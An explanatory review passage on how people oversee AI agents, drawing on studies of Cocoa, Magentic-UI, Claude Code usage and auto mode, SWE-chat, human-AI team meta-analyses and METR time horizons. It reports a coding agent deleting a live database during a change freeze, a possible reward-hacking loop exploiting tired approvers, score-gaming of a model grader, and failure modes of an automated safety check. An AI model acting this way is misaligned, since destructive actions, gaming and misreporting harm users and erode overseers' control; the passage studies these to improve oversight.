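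The SIMA Team also tried replacing the human raters with a Gemini model. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, the model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 learned from the scored attempts. At first it reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds it passed them all. The same kind of model supplied both the training scores and the final ones, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly rather than from playing better. A second experiment provided a better check. The researchers manually gave instructions to a version trained this way, and it built a shelter within an hour and got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2.

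SIMA 2 still has trouble with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checks on the goal. It also has a short memory because it has to respond quickly. A person working with it for an evening might have to repeat an instruction from the start of the session.

### Sharing the work

In a chat, the person writes a request, the agent returns a result, and the person writes another request to fix it. This becomes awkward in a long task because the plan, results and corrections all end up in one thread. A shared workspace separates them. The person and the agent can both see the plan and results, carry out steps, and hand work to each other.

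For the evening in Cascais, the agent might propose four steps: list restaurants, choose one, check the menu and book a table. The employee decides to choose the restaurant because they know the clients. The agent produces its list and stops. The employee deletes two noisy places, adds one that a colleague recommended and chooses it. The agent then checks that restaurant's menu. Each step starts from the edited list, so the employee can correct the agent's work without explaining what was wrong with it.

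Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, a system like this for scientists. They first interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said tinkering with ideas was as useful as the final result.

Cocoa works inside a document. The researcher highlights a question, and the agent suggests several plans for answering it. Each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the researcher. The researcher can run the steps one at a time or all together, and Cocoa pauses at each step assigned to the researcher. The researcher can edit the result of a finished step, such as by removing irrelevant papers, and rerun the later steps. If they change a step so much that the rest of the plan no longer makes sense, Cocoa replaces the remaining steps.

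*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft system for tasks that involve websites, code and files. The system asks about anything unclear, then shows the user a plan to edit and accept before it starts. This lets the user add knowledge that the agent lacks. For example, an agent asked to buy a laptop charger might plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one.

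Magentic-UI also shows the web browser the agent is using. The user can take control of it at any moment, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand it back. A coordinating agent treats the user as a member of its team and can assign them a step, such as solving a CAPTCHA.

| Feature | Cocoa | Magentic-UI |
|---|---|---|
| Common workspace | A project document with a side panel for results | A conversation beside a live web browser |
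| Changes to the plan | Before the work starts and after any step | Before the work starts, and to later steps during a pause |
| Who can act | The user assigns each step to themselves or the agent | Agents do most steps, but the user can take over or receive one |
| Handover | At the steps the user has reserved | Whenever the user steps in or the agent asks for help |

Cocoa's approach suits work that people know in advance they want to do themselves, such as choosing the restaurant. Magentic-UI's live handover is better for unexpected problems, such as a booking page that rejects the company card, and a system could offer both.

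### What the tests found

Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 researchers in computer science and related fields, who brought unfinished questions from their own projects. Each person worked on one question with Cocoa and another with an ordinary chat window. Both used the same agent, based on GPT-4o.

| Measure | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the session spent reading results | 54.1% | 33.6% |
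| Share spent changing results or doing their own steps | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| Share spent planning | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Median rating for ease of steering, out of 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Median rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Median rating for usefulness, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Participants found it significantly easier to steer the agent with Cocoa, and they spent less time reading and more time changing things. The differences in planning time and ease of use were not statistically significant. Usefulness ratings were the same, so the evidence supports a gain in control but not in the value of the results. The comparison also can't show which feature helped. An ordinary chat with an editable plan might have done just as well, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been a strong alternative to test.

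Participants using Cocoa changed the wording of only 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. Most gave all the steps to the agent, even those Cocoa had assigned to the participants themselves. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do any steps themselves.

That changed when seven of the participants used Cocoa on their own projects for a week. They kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and running experiments. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main new idea, and said "I don't trust the agent". Seven volunteers who had already tried the system are a small and probably favourable sample. Still, the change suggests that a 90-minute study can underestimate how much of the work people want to do themselves.

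Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with real and simulated users. The real users took part in qualitative studies, which can show how people understand and use the controls. The simulated users helped the agent with GAIA, a test for AI assistants whose questions have definite answers. For these experiments, the researchers drew on Collaborative Gym, an earlier framework that also simulates people working with agents. A simulated user can show whether extra information helps an agent reach a known answer, but is less useful for the evening in Cascais, which doesn't have one.

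### How people use a coding agent

Usage records can show what people do when no researcher is watching. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy included data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic divided each session into turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
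|---|---|---|
| Let Claude act without approving each action | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupted Claude while it was working | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

For automatic approval, newer users had fewer than 50 past sessions and experienced users had about 750. The 5% figure for interruptions comes from users with around 10 sessions.

People who gave Claude more freedom also interrupted it more. When people approve every action, they can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they let Claude act without approval, they have to step in when they see a problem. Anthropic therefore interprets the pattern as a move from approving actions to monitoring them.

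Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some of the increase may only reflect people finding the setting that turns this off. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, so people don't necessarily step in more often as they gain experience with an agent. Experienced customers did interrupt at a higher rate, but the two figures are compatible because they cover different people and count different things.

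Claude also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
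| To get test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude stopped to offer a choice far more often than to clear up a vague request. This makes sense in open-ended work, where several approaches may be reasonable and the choice depends on the person's preference. Some people interrupted Claude even though nothing had gone wrong, because they had what they needed or wanted to take over, much like a Cocoa user who reserves a step.

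These results come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Developers can test code and compare versions before releasing anything, so they may be more willing to let an agent run than someone organising an event would be. Claude classified the records of its own behaviour, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

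### Corrections between turns

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset of conversations with coding agents. It was first released in April 2026 and had grown by September to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 code repositories. It contains over 229,000 messages from 589 users, who all chose to record and publish their sessions. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

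The researchers looked for interruptions and for what they call pushback, in which the user objects to or redirects the agent's work after a turn has ended. They divided pushback into three kinds:

| Kind of pushback | What the user does | Equivalent for the evening in Cascais |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing information or changes the direction | "One of them is vegetarian, so look for somewhere else" |
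| Rejection | Refuses or reverses the work | "Cancel that table" |
| Failure report | Points out that the result doesn't work | "The booking link gives an error" |

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so people could usually wait for the agent to finish before correcting it.

Pushback doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. The researchers count a change of requirements as a correction, so the category includes both users who see the result and think of something better and users who have to repeat an ignored instruction. In open-ended work, some of this back-and-forth helps people work out what they want.

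The exact rate is also uncertain because a language model labelled the messages. In a test on 100 messages that people had labelled, the model correctly identified whether a message was pushback 79% of the time and chose the right category 67% of the time. The sample also usually leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, and about 16% of its sessions came from the company that makes the recording tool.

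In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the rate was so much lower than in Anthropic's study. The two studies cover different users and tasks, and Anthropic's clearest result was for the most complex work, while the 3% figure is an average. The counting method may also matter, because SWE-chat appears to count uses of a special tool for asking the user questions, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. The data don't show which study better reflects how often agents ask.

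### People pay more attention to plans

Newer data suggest that people care most about deciding what the agent will do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier identified the important decisions in each session and labelled who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change.

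People who knew the subject could delegate more. A novice's message led to about five actions by Claude, and an expert's led to about 12. The study counted people as experts if they understood the task, whatever their job. An accountant who had never programmed would count as an expert on a script for checking accounts if they knew exactly which rules it had to enforce. Similarly, an employee who knows the clients well can give the agent a much better brief for the evening, even if they have never organised one.

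People also objected to plans more often than to individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Similarly, in SWE-chat, the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns was to finish its plan and prepare to start work, although such actions were only 0.1% of all actions.

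A plan is easier to judge than a technical command, and it takes little effort to change before the work begins. That supports the emphasis on editable plans in Cocoa and Magentic-UI. But the gap between 39% and 3% may have other causes. Most commands are probably harmless, and Anthropic suspects that many people approve them without reading them. If so, their oversight may also be ineffective.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. An automated check now blocks actions that look dangerous and allows the rest, so users no longer have to approve each one. The increase in automatic approval from 20% to over 40% happened when users still had to choose it. Any later increase would be weak evidence of trust, because users now get automatic approval by default.

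### Was it the right moment?

Usage records can show how many questions and interruptions occurred, but not whether each one came at the right time. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A question whose answer changed nothing can look the same in the records as one that saved hours of work. An interruption ten minutes into a task could be well timed, or it could have been needed after the first minute. The records also don't include questions that the agent should have asked but didn't.

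Mozannar and colleagues had to decide how often Magentic-UI should turn to the user. They had no "ground truth signals" for the right time to interrupt, so they chose a rule by testing the system informally. During the work, the agent asks the user for clarification or help only after the other agents have failed. This saves the user time, but the agents may spend several minutes on something the user could have answered at once. The researchers suggest that experiments with simulated users could help set such rules more precisely, although simulated users have no other work to interrupt.

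*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied reports of 695 serious incidents involving chatbots and other deployed agents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, and its user found out only afterwards. What people could see, stop or undo depended on the agent's setup as well as the model, and users often had to either delegate everything or do the work by hand. But the reports seldom included details such as which actions needed approval. They also covered only failures, so they can't show how often a timely question prevented one.

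A more direct test would be to restart the same task from the same point, once with the question and once without it, and compare the results. Researchers can do this with code or a video game by saving a copy of its state. For the evening in Cascais, they could compare two plans but not two real evenings with the same clients, and people would still have to judge which plan was better.

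## Does keeping a person involved improve the result?

The answer depends on the comparison. A person and an AI system working together can do better than the person alone, the AI alone, or both. A company deciding whether to give its staff a booking agent needs the comparison with staff working alone. If it already has the agent and is deciding whether employees should check its bookings, it needs the comparison with the agent working alone.

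Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call it augmentation when the pair beats the person alone, and synergy when the pair beats both. They illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who showed people each case along with an AI's prediction. The AI was equally accurate in both of these tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Outcome |
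|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Synergy |

For the hotel reviews, the AI would have done better without the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

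### Results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table uses effect sizes, as in the car assistant experiment.

| Comparison | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
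| The same, for tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involved creating something | 0.19 |
| The same, when the person was better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but the result for these tasks was significantly better than for tasks that involved making a choice. The last two rows matter most for current systems because AI has improved a great deal since 2023. It now outperforms people at more tasks, and adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better alone.

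However, most of these experiments were very different from the Lisbon trip. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but too uncertain to rule out zero. The analysis also left out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone. The Lisbon trip is partly such a task, because the booking agent cannot choose the right hotel until the employee mentions Cascais.

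The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions where participants were told them.

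People and AI tended to work together better when people were shown the right answers afterward, especially if the AI also explained itself. When people got explanations but not the right answers, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.31. When they got both, the pair did better, with an effect size of 0.30. Explanations may mislead people until they can compare them with what happened.

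That result is promising but uncertain. The range of plausible values for the 0.30 includes zero, and none of the experiments compared otherwise identical groups with and without the right answers. If the pattern holds, people should learn to supervise an agent faster in jobs where they discover its mistakes sooner. A programmer can run a test and see within seconds that the agent was wrong, but an employee who approves a hotel in April may not find out until the trip in June.

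### Editing an agent's plan

People can intervene at more points when an agent takes many steps than when a model makes a single prediction. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two of these points, planning and execution, with 248 people recruited online. An agent wrote a numbered plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

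The table shows how often the task ended correctly for three of the six tasks, along with the average for all six:

| Task | Agent alone | Person edited the plan | Person supervised the actions | Person did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set weekday alarms, with a different time on Thursday | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a week in Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
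| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Overall, the four groups did not differ significantly, but involvement had clear effects on particular tasks. In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, but the system could take only one action per step, so it skipped the second exchange. People who only supervised the actions couldn't add the missing step, and most of those who could edit the plan didn't notice the problem.

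The plan for the alarm task was already correct, and people's edits made it worse. The plan for the trip to Japan was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the instructions. People who supervised the agent's actions could replace that itinerary, but people who edited only the plan could not. Involving a person therefore helped when that person could change the part that was wrong, but it risked damaging work that was already correct.

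Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Three of the six plans were flawed. Among people who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and group. Being able to edit the plans did not make people better at judging them. One participant left most of the plans unchanged because "they looked fine". The researchers think the plans were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of the request.

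Taking part also required more effort and made people less confident in the result. But the participants were handling invented bank accounts and holidays, so they had no private knowledge to contribute. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model now, and got about a third of the tasks wrong even with a perfect plan. A current agent would make fewer errors for people to fix, and its plans would more often be good already, so people's changes would be more likely to make them worse.

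Correcting a system can also change people's opinion of it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), some participants redrew the boxes that a system had placed around objects in images. They gave it lower accuracy ratings than participants who only marked its answers right or wrong did, although the system was equally accurate for both groups. All the participants also wrongly thought it was getting worse.

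When the task was instead to choose the words that best showed a text's topic, this difference disappeared. Participants thought the system was improving, although it still wasn't changing. The researchers attribute the contrast to the second task being partly a matter of opinion. So an employee who keeps fixing an agent's dates might start to distrust a good agent, and one who keeps adjusting its restaurant choices might believe it is learning when it isn't.

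### The irony of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but still has to step in when the system fails. It usually fails on the hardest cases, which the operator is then poorly prepared to handle.

Suppose a travel manager books 50 trips a month by hand and knows which hotels are far from the meetings. The company then gives the bookings to an AI agent, and for two years the manager sees only the trips that go wrong. By then, some hotels have closed and the manager has forgotten others. The manager is still in the loop but knows less about hotels than before the agent took over.

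Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to current agents. They describe several ways in which supervision gets worse:

- Attention falls when a system rarely needs help, so people are more likely to miss an error when one finally appears.
- People lose situation awareness, so someone called in at step 140 may not know what the agent decided at step 12.
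- People who stop doing a task lose some of the skill they need to judge it, and people who never learned it may not acquire that skill at all.
- Repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop reading.

Agents make these problems worse because the user has to supervise the agent while trying to get a task done. An employee using one to book a trip, for example, has to judge each step, remember the earlier ones and foresee what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, searches and messages faster than anyone can review them, and its account of its own work may be unreliable.

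Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often treat approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired people approve any plan that reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour smooth plans over good ones, and people will find the resulting plans even easier to approve without thinking. This would be a form of reward hacking that exploits people's fatigue.

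The paper sums up its argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that reviews other people's research and includes no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence comes from people writing essays with a chatbot or reporting their own difficulty concentrating. This evidence makes the loss of skill plausible, but it does not measure how much worse people get at supervising agents after a year of doing it. There is more direct evidence for what happens within a single session.

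### Approving commands by hand

When Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code, it published a comparison with manual approval. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product and automatic review lets the agent work longer without interruption. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run.

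The testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the automated check did not get worse.

The testers refused only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. If either the testers or the check could have blocked a command, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%, but a person would have had to answer every request.

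This is strong evidence against relying on routine approval, but the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also found less serious unintended harm in real sessions with automatic review than in those with manual approval. That comparison is weaker evidence because it covered only sessions a safety system had flagged, and because people using the two modes may have been doing different work.

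Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its automated review missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the review had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite its history.

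The user knows what they meant by "clean up", so a careful user could add something the check lacks. The company warns against replacing careful human review with the check when the work affects critical infrastructure.

### Longer tasks and faster agents

The approval test involved single commands, but agents can now complete far longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it is doubling about every 3.6 months.

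A horizon of 27 hours means that the agent fails half of the tasks of that length, so a person or a reliable automatic test still has to identify the failures. The agent may take much less than 27 hours to finish such a task.

If reviewing a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a 27-hour task needs 2.7 hours of review. A team that gives its agents ten such tasks a day needs 27 hours of review a day, or more than three people who do nothing else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who supervise them. Reviewers may start approving work by reflex long before a visible failure reveals the problem. Well-placed checkpoints reduce the number of reviews, but a person still has to understand the work at each one.

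The exact time horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the estimate is 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

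Everyday work may also be harder for agents than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which argues against forecasts of rapid progress, compares estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap suggests that people still have plenty to contribute to ordinary research work.

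Judgement is one thing a person probably adds. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company most needs a competent reviewer for tasks like these because they have no automatic check.

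### Moving people to goals and exceptions

One response is to stop asking people to watch each step. People would set the goal, approve the plan and deal with unusual cases, and automated checks would handle the rest. For the Lisbon trip, the employee would tell the agent where the meetings are and how much the company can spend. The agent would contact the employee again only if it could not meet both conditions or was about to make an irreversible payment.

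The best evidence for this approach is the approval test, in which people added almost nothing to the automated check and paid less attention with each request. The meta-analysis supports it for tasks the AI already does better than people, and the alarm task shows that a person can spoil good work. People also seem to take plans more seriously than commands, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often.

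But approving the plan is not enough, as the flawed plans in He and colleagues' experiment show. Handling only the exceptions also puts people in the position Bainbridge described, where they face the hardest cases without the routine work that would have prepared them. They see only the cases that the automated check recognises as unusual, so an airport hotel at a good price would never reach the employee.

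### Keeping people in practice

The other response is to design the work so that people stay capable of supervising it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's, which makes them less likely to simply adopt its answer. Reviewers could also regularly do some of the work without AI, take breaks, and review related actions together instead of one at a time. A company could choose people who do not benefit from approving the work, and stop rewarding reviewers for speed.

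The case for this approach rests on Bainbridge's argument, the decline in attention during the approval test, and the bird experiment, in which skilled people greatly improved an AI's answers. Berger and colleagues add that people may need to see results to learn when to trust an AI, and they cannot see them if they have left the task altogether.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to read, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. But the objection has some support from Berger and colleagues, who found in three studies with detailed records that people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful information about its performance. Practice and friction also take time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that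 people dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want developers to build AI specifically to work with people on AI research. Under their proposal, called co-improvement, people and AI systems would choose problems, design experiments, analyse errors and develop safety methods together, and both would become more capable. They reject the alternative of AI that improves itself without people.

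Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement, in which people and AI do research together, would be faster as well as safer. Researchers took many wrong turns before past breakthroughs, and Weston and Foerster expect a strong AI partner to shorten that search. They also note that AI systems tend to improve at whatever developers measure and train. The systems got better at coding after developers put much effort into it, so tests of how well an AI collaborates could lead to similar progress. Weston and Foerster have not run an experiment comparing co-improvement with research by AI alone.

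Newsroom America also mentions a November 2026 study by METR, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That suggests researchers achieve more with AI than without it, but it does not show that researchers and AI together are faster than AI would be alone. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. If the pattern in the meta-analysis continues, keeping researchers involved in those areas could slow the work down.

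The argument that involving researchers makes AI safer does not depend on speed. An AI told to "solve AI" might pursue that goal in a way that ignores what people need, and researchers who take part at each stage have more chances to notice. This could justify some loss of performance, just as a company might accept slower bookings to keep control of its payment card. But if researchers approve work they no longer understand, their involvement would make the work neither faster nor safer.

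A company can test whether its reviewers still catch mistakes by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. For example, it could occasionally put a hotel in the wrong town into a draft itinerary, then remove the error before the agent pays. If most reviewers approve the draft, their approval is not protecting travellers. The company could then try fewer reviews, more practice or a different reviewer, and plant another error to see whether the change helped.
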